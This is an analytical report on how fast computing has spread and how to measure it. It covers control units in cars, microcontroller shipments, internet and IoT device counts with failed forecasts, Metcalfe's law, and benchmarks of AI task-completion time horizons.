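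We can estimate a minimum growth rate for ordinary cars even though the sources count different units. Turley's average car of 2002 had a dozen processors, and so at most a dozen ECUs, since each ECU has at least one processor. The Post-Gazette's basic car of 2010 had at least 30 ECUs. If both figures are right, the number of ECUs in ordinary cars grew by at least 12% a year. Cheap cars also gained ECUs faster than expensive ones after 2009, as features such as adaptive cruise control and automatic emergency braking became standard. Growth in the premium count was slowing, much as logistic growth does near its ceiling.

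Software grew faster than the number of electronic control units, at least at first. GM's 1981 engine controls ran about 50,000 lines of code, and by 2009 a premium car had close to 100 million, a doubling about every two and a half years. In 2008 the research firm Frost & Sullivan expected 200 to 300 million lines "in the near future", but Charette's 2021 example, a Ford F-150 pickup, had a little over 150 million. Lines of code are also a poor measure of capability. A former automotive engineer told IEEE Spectrum that about a third of a car's software only diagnosed faults.

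### Why carmakers are removing boxes

Every added ECU needs power and a network connection, and its sensors may be at the other end of the car. According to McKinsey's 2023 article, the wiring often takes up 20% of the budget for a car's electrical and electronic systems. Workers install most of it by hand. Having many ECUs also makes software updates slow and risky, because the carmaker has to send the right version to each one and be able to undo the change if one update fails.

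Repairs had become difficult as well. Broy told IEEE Spectrum that more than half of the ECUs that mechanics replaced had nothing wrong with them. Mechanics replaced them because they couldn't find the actual fault. *How Rivian Developed Its Zonal Architecture In Just Two Years* (Kothari, 2025) reports that the owner of an early Rivian electric pickup waited nearly a year for repairs after a minor crash damaged a side camera. To replace the camera, the service center had to take out the seats, the dashboard and all the wiring.

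Meanwhile, a single chip had become powerful enough to do the work of several older ones. Schneier on Security's *The Software-Defined Car* (2023) quotes a report describing engineers combining separate functions in a few domain controllers. A domain controller handles one kind of function for the whole car, such as entertainment or driver assistance, while a zonal controller handles whatever devices are near it.

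The front left corner of a car, for example, might have a headlight, a wheel-speed sensor, a parking sensor and a radar. In a car with domain controllers, these could connect to four different boxes. In a zonal design, they all connect to one nearby box, the zonal controller, which passes their data along a single fast cable to a central computer. The central computer makes the difficult decisions, while the zonal controller mostly collects signals and switches things on and off. McKinsey's expected prices reflect this difference, at $1,000 to $4,000 for a central computer and $50 to $70 for a zonal controller.

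### How fast the change is going

McKinsey's 2023 article forecast that the market for ordinary ECUs would shrink by about 1% a year until 2030, while the market for domain, zonal and central units would grow by 30 to 40% a year. The whole market would grow by about 6% a year. These rates are consistent only if the newer units made up roughly 6 to 11% of spending in 2023. Starting from such a small share, they could grow that fast for seven years without replacing ordinary ECUs.

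The forecast is also for spending, not the number of ECUs. If vehicle production grows by 1% a year, as Hepp and colleagues report for the overall vehicle market, spending on ordinary ECUs per vehicle falls by about 2% a year. Part of that fall could come from cheaper ECUs. S&P Global Mobility estimates that switching to a pure zonal design removes 20 to 30% of a car's ECUs. A car that started with 150 would still have at least 105, more than most premium cars had in 2009.

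In 2023 McKinsey expected 18% of vehicles to have a zonal design in 2030, but by January 2026 Hepp and colleagues at the firm had lowered this to 12%.

| Design | 2025 | 2030 forecast | 2035 forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed, with many separate ECUs | 71% | 47% | 23% |
| Domain controllers | 27% | 41% | 44% |
| Zonal controllers | 2% | 12% | 33% |

The delay is partly because carmakers often introduce new electronics with new electric models, many of which are late. Old software is another reason. In April 2023 S&P Global Mobility noted that Tesla and the Chinese maker Nio had no older designs to preserve, while Volkswagen had to manage functions for a huge range of models and had put off its zonal design until after 2030.

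Hepp and colleagues expect spending on ordinary ECUs to fall from $104 billion in 2030 to $91 billion in 2035, while spending on central and zonal units more than triples. Ordinary ECUs would still make up 44% of spending on control units in 2035.

S&P Global's *Hitting the software wall* (2026) explains why driver assistance is especially hard to merge with other functions. Regulators don't require a safety function to have its own processor, but they do require evidence that it works safely, and that evidence costs more to produce when functions share a computer. If the music player and the emergency brakes use the same processor, the carmaker has to show that a crash in the music software can never delay the brakes. If they use separate computers, the hardware provides much of that protection. S&P Global expects domain controllers to remain the largest part of the industry for at least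 another decade and says that zonal and central designs do not yet have a significant market share.

McKinsey partly agrees. It expects domain controllers to be more common than zonal ones in 2035, but it expects older distributed designs to remain the most common until at least 2030. The two firms may be classifying cars differently, since a car can have one domain controller and dozens of ordinary ECUs. Either way, most new cars still have many separate ECUs, and only a minority of makers are reducing the number.

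### One car before and after

Rivian is one of those makers, and it published figures for the same models before and after the change. *Meet the new R1S and R1T* describes the second generation of Rivian's electric SUV and pickup, introduced in June 2024. They look much like the first generation, so most of the differences are internal.

| | First generation | Second generation |
|---|---|---|
| ECUs | 17 | 7 |
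| Wiring | | 1.6 miles shorter and 44 pounds lighter |
| Operations per second of the driver-assistance computer | About 25 trillion | Over 250 trillion |

Rivian gives the new computer's speed and says it is ten times as powerful as the old one, which implies 25 trillion for the old one. These claims come from Rivian's advertising, but the company has little reason to get the number of boxes wrong.

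The new count of seven ECUs is still not completely clear, because Rivian's description adds up to eight: one each for infotainment, autonomy, vehicle access, the drive units and battery management, and three for everything else. A possible explanation, based on Kothari's article, is that the infotainment and autonomy computers sit on top of each other, so Rivian may count them as one.

The number of ECUs fell by 59%, but the car's total computing power almost certainly rose. Rivian doesn't publish the speed of the other ECUs, but the total rises fivefold, from 50 trillion to 250 trillion operations per second, even on the very unfavorable assumption that the other 16 in the old car could together do 25 trillion and the other six in the new one can do nothing. If the other ECUs contribute very little in both cars, the total rises about tenfold and the average per ECU about 24-fold. Someone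 who measured computing power by counting ECUs would conclude that it had fallen by more than half.

Rivian is not typical. Vidya Rajagopalan, who leads its electrical hardware, says in Popular Science's *How Rivian reduced electrical wiring by 1.6 miles and 44 pounds* that other manufacturers have between 40 and 150 ECUs per vehicle, so Rivian had unusually few to begin with. Rivian also writes most of its own software. A company that buys each function from a different supplier can't merge ECUs as easily, because it would first have to get the suppliers' programs to run together on one machine.

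Computing power also doesn't directly measure what the car can do. Both generations have Highway Assist, which steers, brakes and accelerates on certain highways while the driver supervises. The first extra driving feature Rivian announced for the new computer was changing lanes on command. The tenfold increase in computing power therefore brought only a modest improvement at first, though it may allow much more later.

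### How much of the driving new cars can do

A more direct way to measure intelligent function in cars is to ask how much of the driving they can take over. SAE International, an engineering standards body, defines six levels:

- Level 0: the person does all the driving, though the car may give warnings or brake in an emergency.
- Level 1: the car can control either its steering or its speed.
- Level 2: the car can control both, but the person has to watch the road the whole time.
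- Level 3: the car drives itself in certain conditions, and the person can look away but must take over when asked.
- Level 4: the car drives itself within a certain area or set of conditions and needs nobody ready to take over.
- Level 5: the car can drive itself anywhere a person could.

Hepp and colleagues estimate the share of new vehicles sold at each level.

| Level | 2025 | 2030 forecast | 2035 forecast |
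|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 64% | 43% | 31% |
| 2 | 36% | 52% | 52% |
| 3 | Under 1% | 5% | 16% |
| 4 and above | Under 1% | Under 1% | 1% |

By 2021 even cheap cars were approaching 100 ECUs, but almost two-thirds of the vehicles sold in 2025 could not automatically steer and control their speed at the same time. Practically none could drive without a person watching. The Rivian has seven ECUs and automates more of the driving than most cars that have many times as many.

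The forecasts for levels 3 and above deserve some caution. Hepp and colleagues describe level 3 as requiring the driver to monitor the road, which is SAE's rule for level 2, so their boundary between the two may not be the standard one. Earlier forecasts were also much too high. IEEE's *Automotive Market Driver* (2019), part of an industry roadmap, cited a scenario in which up to 15% of the passenger vehicles sold in 2030 would be fully autonomous. McKinsey now forecasts less than 1% for that year, even with level 4 included.

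More capable driving systems may reduce the number of electronic control units (ECUs) in a car. Hepp and colleagues argue that the large AI models used to recognize surroundings and plan a route require carmakers to move from distributed ECUs to central computers. If so, a falling ECU count could indicate that a car does more of its own driving, though carmakers may also merge ECUs only to save on wiring.

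Sales by level have their own weakness because they depend on prices, regulations and what buyers want as well as on what engineers can build. Waymo's few thousand driverless taxis operate at level 4, but they are too few to show up among 90 million new vehicles a year. The shares therefore measure how widely driving automation has spread, and they would hardly change if the best system became twice as good.

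## Chips made and devices connected

Cars account for a little over 40% of the money spent on microcontrollers, according to the market research firm IC Insights (Design & Reuse, *Microcontrollers Get a Lift from Automotive After 2021 Rebound*, 2022). Appliances, phones, factory machines and bank cards account for most of the rest, so worldwide microcontroller shipments are a broader measure of how fast processors are spreading than cars alone. Shipments have grown for most of this century, but far more slowly than the 83% a year that Hilbert and López found for application-specific computing capacity up to 2007.

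### Estimates for the year 2000

In *Embedded Systems and the Microprocessor*, Tredennick and Shimamoto (2000) wrote that shipments of embedded microprocessors might exceed 5 billion a year, compared with more than 140 million PCs. Tennenhouse used a projection of 8.3 billion processors of all kinds for 2000. In a later talk, described in ADTmag's *Intel Invests in Embedded Processor Development*, he gave a figure of 8.5 billion a year for embedded processors alone.

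Four-bit chips may explain the gap. They handle numbers only up to 15 in one step, which is enough for a timer or a remote control. Some analysts may not have thought them worth counting. About 6.5 billion of the chips in Tennenhouse's projection were four-bit or eight-bit microcontrollers. Turley reported soon afterwards that makers were selling more than a quarter of a billion eight-bit chips a month, or a little over 3 billion a year. That leaves about 3.4 billion four-bit chips, and without them the projection falls to 4.9 billion. This explanation is a guess, since neither estimate came with a full account of what it covered.

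The share that went into PCs depends less on the definition, at 2.7% on the lower estimate and 1.8% on the higher one. Slater's total of more than ten billion microprocessors is harder to reconcile with either estimate, because it was supposed to cover all those made up to the end of 1999 but equals only one or two years of shipments at these rates. He was probably counting a narrower group of chips or giving a very cautious minimum.

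### Microcontrollers since 2012

IC Insights later published counts of microcontrollers alone. Design & Reuse's *Microcontroller Sales Regain Momentum After Slump* (2015) gives totals for 2012 and 2014, and IC Insights' 2022 figures include a total for 2021. The growth rates in these sources and in Clarke's *MCU market to reach $20 billion in 2019* (2018) imply totals for most of the years in between.

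| Year | Microcontrollers shipped (billions) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 17.3 | Published total |
| 2013 | 16.0 | From growth of 16% in 2014 |
| 2014 | 18.6 | Published total |
| 2016 | 21.2 | From growth of 22% in 2017 |
| 2017 | 25.8 | From a forecast of 30.6 for 2018, up 18.5% |
| 2018 | 28.1 | From a fall of 9% in 2019 |
| 2019 | 25.5 | From growth of 8% in 2020 |
| 2020 | 27.6 | From growth of 12% in 2021 |
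| 2021 | 30.9 | Published total |

From 2012 to 2021 shipments grew by 6.7% a year ((30.9/17.3)^(1/9) − 1), a rate that doubles them every 11 years. Growth slowed from about 8% a year up to 2018 to 3% a year over the next three years.

None of the figures in the table is a forecast for its own year. IC Insights' forecasts were often too high, so mixing them with actual shipments would overstate growth. In August 2015 the firm expected 25.4 billion units that year, according to I-Connect007's *Microcontroller Unit Shipments Surge but Falling Prices Sap Sales Growth* (2015). The table's total for 2016 is 17% lower than that. In 2018 the firm forecast 43.8 billion units for 2022, but in 2022 it forecast only 35.8 billion for 2026, based on growth of 3% a year.

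Market research firms sell their recent unit counts to subscribers, but published prices and spending allow a rough estimate. IoT Analytics' *IoT MCU market* puts spending on microcontrollers at $23.2 billion in 2024. TechInsights' *McClean Report February 2025* (2025) forecast that the average price would fall by five cents in 2025 to $1.01, which implies a 2024 price of $1.06. Dividing spending by price gives about 22 billion units in 2024, 29% fewer than in 2021.

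Some of that fall may come from a change in what analysts count. The average price was only 64 cents in 2021, and its large rise since then is easier to explain if the newer figures leave out many of the cheapest chips. But some of the fall is real, because manufacturers bought more chips than they needed during the shortage that began in 2021. SemiMedia reports that an executive at STMicroelectronics, a large European chip maker, blamed excess stock for 60% of the company's drop in sales. Shipments measure what chip makers sell, so the 2021 record included chips that sat in warehouses. The market had not recovered by 2025, when its value fell by about 0.3%, according to SemiMedia (2026). Unless the definition changed, the forecast of 35.8 billion for 2026 now looks far too high.

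### What the chips were for

About half of the microcontrollers shipped in 2014, or 9.2 billion, went into smartcards such as bank cards, transit passes and identity cards. The chip in a typical bank card gets its power from the card reader and runs only during a purchase, when it proves that the card is genuine. These chips sold for about 28 cents each and brought in less than a fifth of the industry's revenue.

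Smartcards also distort the trend. Total shipments fell by 7% in 2013 because smartcard shipments fell by 22%, as governments delayed new card programs. Shipments for everything else rose by 10%, from 7.9 billion to 8.7 billion. By 2018 the smartcard share had fallen to about 40%. If that share applies to the 28.1 billion in the table, shipments for everything else grew by about 16% a year between 2014 and 2018, compared with 11% for the total. The total therefore understates how fast processors spread into other products, at least for those four years.

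The chips were also getting more powerful. IC Insights expected 2015 to be the first year that 32-bit microcontrollers, which handle much larger numbers in one step, outsold four-bit and eight-bit ones. In 2022 it predicted that 32-bit chips would make up almost three-quarters of microcontroller spending by 2026.

Very few microcontrollers went into products connected to the internet. IC Insights counted 306 million in new internet-connected systems in 2014, or 1.6% of that year's shipments, and forecast 1.4 billion for 2019, or about 5%. These figures exclude chips that communicate only inside a product, such as those on a car's internal network. Even so, the growth in processors and the growth in connections, which forecasters cite together, mostly involved different chips.

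### Computers and their cores

According to Turley, early IBM PCs already had about half a dozen processors in addition to the main one. When Windows froze on later PCs, the keyboard lights sometimes kept working because the keyboard's own processor controlled them.

The main processor has changed more. Until 2005, nearly every desktop PC's main processor had one core. Intel and AMD then started selling chips with two, and by 2024 Intel's top desktop chips had 24 and some server chips had 192. Going from one core to 24 in 20 years is 17% growth a year, or a doubling every 4.4 years. Most buyers choose cheaper chips, so the average number of cores grew more slowly.

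Extra processors are useful only if programmers use them. Turley's example is the Sega Saturn, a 1990s game console with four 32-bit processors. Programmers on deadline often wrote games that used only one or two processors, which made the games less appealing. Turley thinks the complexity probably contributed to Sega's exit from the console business.

Sales of PCs and smartphones have stopped growing. Analysts estimate that makers shipped around 350 million PCs in 2011, about the same number in 2021, and roughly 260 million in 2024. Smartphone shipments peaked at nearly 1.5 billion in 2016 and were about 1.2 billion in 2024. In rich countries most people who want a smartphone already have one, and they keep it longer than they used to. When about 22 billion microcontrollers are included in the count, PCs' main processors now make up roughly 1% of the total, and those of PCs and smartphones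 together make up about 6%.

### People online

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, publishes the standard estimates of how many people use the internet. IT-Online's *Despite 6,3bn people online, digital divides persist* (2026) reports the ITU's latest figures, which are 6.1 billion people in 2025 and 6.3 billion, or 76% of the world's population, in 2026. ABC Color's *La tasa de personas conectadas a internet en el mundo* (2026) reports the ITU's figures for earlier years, which are 15% of the population in 2005, 25% in 2009 and 50% in 2019.

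| Period | Share of people online | Growth in the share per year | Percentage points added per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 to 2009 | 15% to 25% | 13.6% | 2.5 |
| 2009 to 2019 | 25% to 50% | 7.2% | 2.5 |
| 2019 to 2026 | 50% to 76% | 6.2% | 3.7 |
| 2025 to 2026 | 74% to 76% | 2.7% | 2.0 |

Proportional growth has slowed throughout, even though a larger share of the world's population came online each year after 2019 than before. A logistic curve behaves this way in its middle stretch. The share of people online can't exceed 100%, and a logistic curve with that ceiling and an initial growth rate of 14% a year stays within about five percentage points of the ITU's figures at all four dates. At 76% of the ceiling, the curve's growth rate is 0.14 × (1 − 0.76), or about 3% a year, close to the latest growth figure.

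But a single curve for the world combines very different countries. In high-income countries 93% of people are online, so the number of users can grow by at most another 8%. In low-income countries only 32% are, so the number could still triple. Growth has slowed in rich countries because nearly everybody is connected, but that can't be the reason in poor ones. About 97% of the world's people live within reach of at least a 3G mobile network, so around 1.7 billion of the 2 billion people offline could connect if they had an affordable device and a reason to use it.

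Comparing ITU figures from different editions is risky. According to Creamer Media's *Global number of Internet users increases, but the digital divide remains*, the 2025 edition put internet use in low-income countries at 23%. A nine-point jump in one year is hard to believe, and most of it probably comes from revised data or changes in which countries count as low-income.

### Internet hosts

Before anyone had good estimates of users, people measured the internet by its hosts, the machines with their own addresses on the network. Kurzweil's curve of the internet's growth uses such a count. The longest survey, run by the Internet Systems Consortium, found about 1.3 million hosts in January 1993, 72 million in January 2000, 730 million in January 2010 and just over a billion in January 2019. Growth averaged 77% a year from 1993 to 2000, 26% from 2000 to 2010 and less than 4% from 2010 to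 2019.

The last slowdown in the host count is poor evidence of how many machines were online. The internet's original addressing system has only about 4.3 billion addresses, and when they became scarce, engineers arranged for many devices to share one. Thirty devices in a house may share a single public address, which belongs to the router, and mobile operators do the same with thousands of phones. The host count therefore stopped tracking the number of devices just as phones and household gadgets were coming online in large numbers.

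### Counting connected devices

Analysts now estimate the number of devices more directly. They use the term "internet of things" (IoT) for connected products other than phones and computers, such as meters, cameras and light bulbs. IoT Business News' *State of IoT 2025* (2025) reports that the research firm IoT Analytics estimated 18.5 billion such devices in 2024. Salivio's *Enterprise IoT hits USD $324bn as AI drives autonomy* (2026) gives the firm's later estimate of 21.1 billion at the end of 2025, an increase of 14%. According to TelcoNews' *Global IoT devices to exceed 20 billion in 2024, led by China* (2025), the firm bases its estimates on sales of wireless chips and on a tracker of mobile-network connections. It tries to count only active connections.

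Analysts can estimate how many devices are in use from annual sales and discards, but they must then judge what share is actually online. In IEEE Spectrum's *Popular Internet of Things Forecast of 50 Billion Devices by 2020* (2016), an IHS Markit analyst puts that share at 90% for phones and other communications devices but perhaps 50% for cars and their accessories.

Small differences in assumptions about how long devices last and how many are connected can greatly change estimates of the number online. Suppose makers sell 4 billion devices every year. If devices last five years and owners connect half of them, 10 billion are online. If devices last eight years and owners connect 90% of them, almost 29 billion are online.

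Definitions matter even more. *IoT forecast* (Saunders and Kasujee, 2026) predicts 8.4 billion IoT connections in 2034, while IoT Analytics' forecasts imply nearly 50 billion. The lower figure probably leaves out most devices that use Wi-Fi or Bluetooth. According to the network equipment maker Ericsson, these short-range connections made up 86% of all IoT connections in 2020, so a total without them would be about a seventh as large.

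The number of connected devices is not limited by the number of people, and it is growing about four times as fast as the number of people online. IoT Analytics expects it to keep growing by about 13% a year, reach 39 billion in 2030, and grow more slowly after that.

### The forecast of 50 billion

The best-known prediction about connected devices is that there would be 50 billion of them by 2020. Hans Vestberg, then the new chief executive of Ericsson, made it at a press conference in February 2010, according to Converge Digest's *Ericsson's Vestberg* (2010). He repeated it a month later in an interview with Mehta (*Ericsson CEO*, 2010), describing a "vision" of pacemakers, cash registers and electricity meters that constantly send data to computers.

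Vestberg was confident partly because many people in the industry had earlier underestimated mobile phones, believing they would never pass a billion subscribers. By the end of 2009 there were 4.6 billion subscriptions. His company had an interest in the forecast, because it sold the equipment and services the new devices would need.

Ericsson's white paper *More than 50 Billion Connected Devices* gave some supporting figures. It forecast 3 billion well-off subscribers, 1.5 billion vehicles and 3 billion utility meters by 2020. Subscribers in mature markets would typically have five to ten devices each. Even if all 3 billion subscribers had that many, these groups would total about 20 to 35 billion devices. The rest of the 50 billion had to come from industry, public services and products that nobody had yet thought of connecting.

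The white paper also expected chip makers to have shipped 100 billion processors in total by 2020, each able to process information and communicate. The totals in the table above add up to about 180 billion microcontrollers between 2012 and 2020, even without 2015, so the forecast did not fall short for lack of processors. Most of these microcontrollers had no radio, and connecting a product costs money and requires somebody who wants the data.

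Cisco, which makes networking equipment, reached the same number by another route. Evans (2011), in *The Internet of Things*, started with an estimate of 500 million connected devices in 2003. He combined it with a study of internet routing data in which Chinese researchers found that the internet doubled in size every 5.32 years. The arithmetic doesn't produce his forecast:

- After 7 years, 500 million × 2^(7/5.32) gives 1.2 billion devices in 2010.
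- After 17 years, 500 million × 2^(17/5.32) gives 4.6 billion devices in 2020.

Evans instead gave 12.5 billion connected devices for 2010 and 50 billion for 2020, about ten times as many as the method he describes would give. He cites Cisco for the 2010 figure and attributes it to the growth of smartphones and tablets. Starting from 12.5 billion and doubling every 5.32 years gives 46 billion in 2020, so he seems to have reached 50 billion in roughly this way. If so, the forecast depends almost entirely on the 2010 figure, which the paper doesn't derive. The paper says connected devices overtook people in 2008 or 2009, but the method it describes would give fewer devices than people even in 2020.

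In February 2011 Ericsson raised its forecast, saying that the number of connected devices might exceed 50 billion (Converge Digest, *Ericsson Raises Target*, 2011). IBM predicted a trillion by 2015. By the middle of the decade, most forecasters had settled on lower totals of 20 to 31 billion.

| Forecaster | Year of forecast | Devices in 2020 | Phones and computers counted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ericsson | 2010 | 50 billion | Yes |
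| Evans, at Cisco | 2011 | 50 billion | Yes |
| Ericsson | 2015 | 26 billion | Yes |
| Cisco | 2016 | 26.3 billion | Yes |
| Evans, after leaving Cisco | 2016 | 30 billion | Not stated |
| IHS Markit | 2016 | 30.7 billion | Yes |
| IDC | 2016 | 28.1 billion | No |
| Gartner | 2016 | 20.8 billion | No |

Cisco's *Sizes, Shapes and Screens, Oh My* gives the company's lower figure and puts the total for 2015 at 16.3 billion, well short of the 25 billion Evans had forecast for that year. Ericsson was reluctant to admit that its earlier prediction had been wrong. Total Telecom's *Ericsson in U-turn over 50bn connected devices prediction* reports that the company said its forecast of 26 billion confirmed that "we are well on the way" to 50 billion.

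The number of connected devices in 2020 was less than half of the original forecast. IoT Business News' *Broadband IoT set to overtake 2G and 3G* (2021) reprints Ericsson's estimate of 12.4 billion IoT connections that year. Ericsson (2021) separately counted about 8 billion mobile subscriptions. Adding perhaps 2 billion PCs and tablets brings the total to around 22 billion, though this counts some phones more than once because they have multiple subscriptions.

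About two-thirds of the shortfall was in IoT devices on mobile networks, Ericsson's own part of the market. Hunn says in *Ericsson slashes cellular IoT device forecast by 20 billion* that the original forecast included about 20 billion of these devices. The actual number in 2020 was 1.6 billion. Products that did go online mostly used the Wi-Fi or Bluetooth that a home or office already had.

Evans's growth rate has proved more accurate than his total. IoT Analytics puts growth in 2025 at 14%, which would double the number of devices every 5.3 years, almost exactly the rate he took from the routing study. The firm expects IoT devices to pass 50 billion by 2035. Phones and computers would add roughly 10 billion, so a total that includes them, as Vestberg's did, should reach 50 billion around 2030 or 2031, about ten years later than forecast.

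### Metcalfe's law

Adding devices to a network increases the number of possible connections much faster than the number of devices. In a network of n devices, each one can link to n − 1 others. Multiplying n by n − 1 counts every link twice, once from each end, so the number of possible links is

L = n(n − 1)/2

Ten devices have 45 possible links, and 20 devices have 190. For large networks, doubling the number of devices roughly quadruples the number of possible links. Robert Metcalfe, a co-inventor of the Ethernet standard for local networks, used this relationship around 1980 to persuade customers that small networks were worth enlarging. He argued that a network's cost rises in proportion to the number of devices, n, while its value rises in proportion to n², so beyond a certain size a network is worth more than it costs. The claim about value became known as Metcalfe's law.

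The formula for links is simple counting, but the claim about value also assumes that all links are worth about the same. In 2006 Bob Briscoe, Andrew Odlyzko and Benjamin Tilly argued that they aren't, since most people would never use most of the links available to them. Suppose a user's most valuable contact is worth 1, the second 1/2, the third 1/3, and so on. Their total value to the user grows roughly as the natural logarithm of the number of contacts, so it is only about 14 in a network of a million people. With n users, the value of the whole network then grows as n × log n, the formula Kurzweil prefers.

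They also argued that companies don't act as if value grows as n². If it did, the owners of two separate networks of size n could double the total value, from 2n² to (2n)², or 4n², by connecting them. A large network would also gain as much as a small one from the link between them. Yet large internet providers often refuse to connect with small ones unless the small ones pay, which makes more sense if the large provider gains less.

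Metcalfe replied in 2013 with data from Facebook, whose revenue had grown roughly in proportion to the square of its number of users. Later researchers found a similar pattern for the Chinese company Tencent. This is some evidence for the law, but revenue measures only what the companies could charge, and it also rose because they got better at selling advertisements. The right formula probably depends on the network. People value a messaging service mainly for reaching a few close contacts, while a marketplace may benefit from every additional buyer and seller.

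According to IEEE Spectrum, Evans used Metcalfe's law as one input in his forecast of the number of connected devices. The law is poorly suited to this because it describes a network's value at a given size. It can help predict growth only if people buy devices because of that value, and the owner of a connected toaster gains almost nothing when somebody else buys one.

Neither the number of possible links in a network nor the network's value measures its intelligence. During the talk in which Tennenhouse gave his figure of 8.5 billion chips, audience members switched on about 800 tiny modules that Intel researchers had hidden under their chairs. Each module had a processor, a sensor and a radio, and most of them detected one another and formed a network. The network only turned on red lights, even though 800 modules have 319,600 possible links.

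The world's 21.1 billion IoT devices have about 2 × 10²⁰ possible links between them, roughly two million times the 100 trillion connections in a human brain. Hardly any of those links exist, since a typical device communicates only with a router and its maker's servers. Transforma Insights forecasts that one of the two largest groups of connected devices in 2035 will include electronic shelf labels. A shelf label receives a price by radio and displays it, and it would do the same in a network a thousand times as large.

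## Whether hardware growth predicts what AI systems can do

Researchers have to test AI systems on tasks to find out whether they are becoming more capable, because the number of devices doesn't measure capability. They now have enough test results, going back to 2019, to compare with the growth of hardware.

### How long a task a model can complete

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures capability by time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the method. METR runs each model several times on every task, has skilled people do the tasks too, and fits a logistic curve to the model's success rate against the logarithm of the human time. One way to write the curve is

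p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% horizon, and k is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 60 minutes and k is 0.7, the model completes 73% of 15-minute tasks and 38% of two-hour tasks, and its 80% horizon is about 8 minutes.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, and models usually finish them much faster. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks of that length, so the model's chance of completing any one of them can be much higher or lower. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always completed about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

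In a January 2026 revision, METR (2026) put the horizon of the original GPT-4, from March 2023, at 3.5 minutes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from February 2025, reached 60 minutes, and GPT-5 reached 214 minutes in August 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 320 minutes in November 2025, though the 95% interval was 170 to 729 minutes.

The doubling time depends on the start year of the trend line. It was 196 days over the whole period from 2019, which METR rounds to seven months, but 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. It also depends on the tasks used, since METR's older and smaller set gives a doubling time of 165 days since 2023 rather than 131.

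Even in the new set, only 31 of the 228 tasks took a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the times for the rest. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's next update, came out on November 20 and added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that the horizon now doubles every 3.6 months and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. That doubling time, about 110 days, is longer than the 89 days in January's table, but the tasks and models differ too much to conclude that progress has slowed.

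Models did worse on the update's tests of judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Most of METR's earlier tasks were software problems that a program can check. Developers can train models on such problems by rewarding successful attempts, so the main trend covers the kind of work on which progress is easiest.

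### From a single test to an index

GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions, shows how scores on a single test usually rise. Its writers chose questions that people couldn't answer just by searching the web. When they published it in November 2023, GPT-4 got 39% right, compared with 25% for guessing. In September 2024 OpenAI reported that its o1 model scored 77% and that experts with doctorates scored about 70%. By the end of 2025 the best models were above 90%.

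The scores then had little room left to rise, but this does not show whether the models stopped improving. A test with a maximum score produces an S-curve even if the ability it measures keeps growing. Models have also been matching people on tests sooner. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) notes that programs took 15 years to match people at reading the handwritten digits in one standard collection, seven years on the photographs of the ImageNet contest, and nine months on GLUE, a set of language tests.

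The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets around the problem by combining many tests. Each model has a capability C, and each test has a difficulty D and a slope a. Epoch AI chooses the values that best fit all the published scores, using

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a × (C − D)))

On a test of difficulty 140 and slope 0.1, a model of capability 140 scores 50%, and one of capability 170 scores 95%. On a harder test of difficulty 170, the second model scores only 50%, so Epoch AI's index can still distinguish it from a better one. Epoch AI fixed the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. It found that the best score rose by about 15 points a year from April 2024, almost twice as fast as before.

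Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives a rule of thumb that about five ECI points correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% time horizon. Fifteen points a year would then be three doublings, or one every four months. This agrees with METR's recent readings, but it isn't independent confirmation, since the rule comes from the same models.

### Whether capability has a unit

The rule of thumb also shows that the same progress can look steady on one scale and explosive on another. The index rises by a roughly constant number of points a year while the time horizon multiplies. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure can determine which description is right. Nobody has a capability scale on which each extra unit always means the same improvement, the way each extra degree Celsius always means the same amount of warming.

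A small gain in reliability can double the length of the tasks an AI system can complete, so it is a mistake, though a common one, to measure capability in hours. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) do this in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* when they take the seven-month doubling in task length to mean that AI systems become "over three times more capable each year". Suppose a task consists of many steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets 99% of steps right has an even chance of finishing 69 steps, and one that gets 99.5% right has an even chance of finishing 138. The second model can finish twice as many steps because it makes, on average, one fewer mistake in every 200. Something like this may be happening, because *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025) reports that AI agents struggled mainly with stringing actions together rather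 than with the skills needed for single steps.

Other measures of task length give different growth rates. Most recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses 43 sets of tests to estimate how long a task models can complete without this step. It reports a 50% horizon of only about three minutes for models such as GPT-5.5, and a doubling time of about a year since 2019.

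Results from ordinary work are lower too. Naam calculates that models reach 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and nine minutes inside Google, and that estimates based on ECI and METR's tasks are 33 and 41 times as long. Some of the gap comes from how people time tasks, because METR's testers don't know the project they are working on, and Naam reports that an expert might be up to ten times as fast. That still leaves a factor of three or four, which he attributes to how messy real work is.

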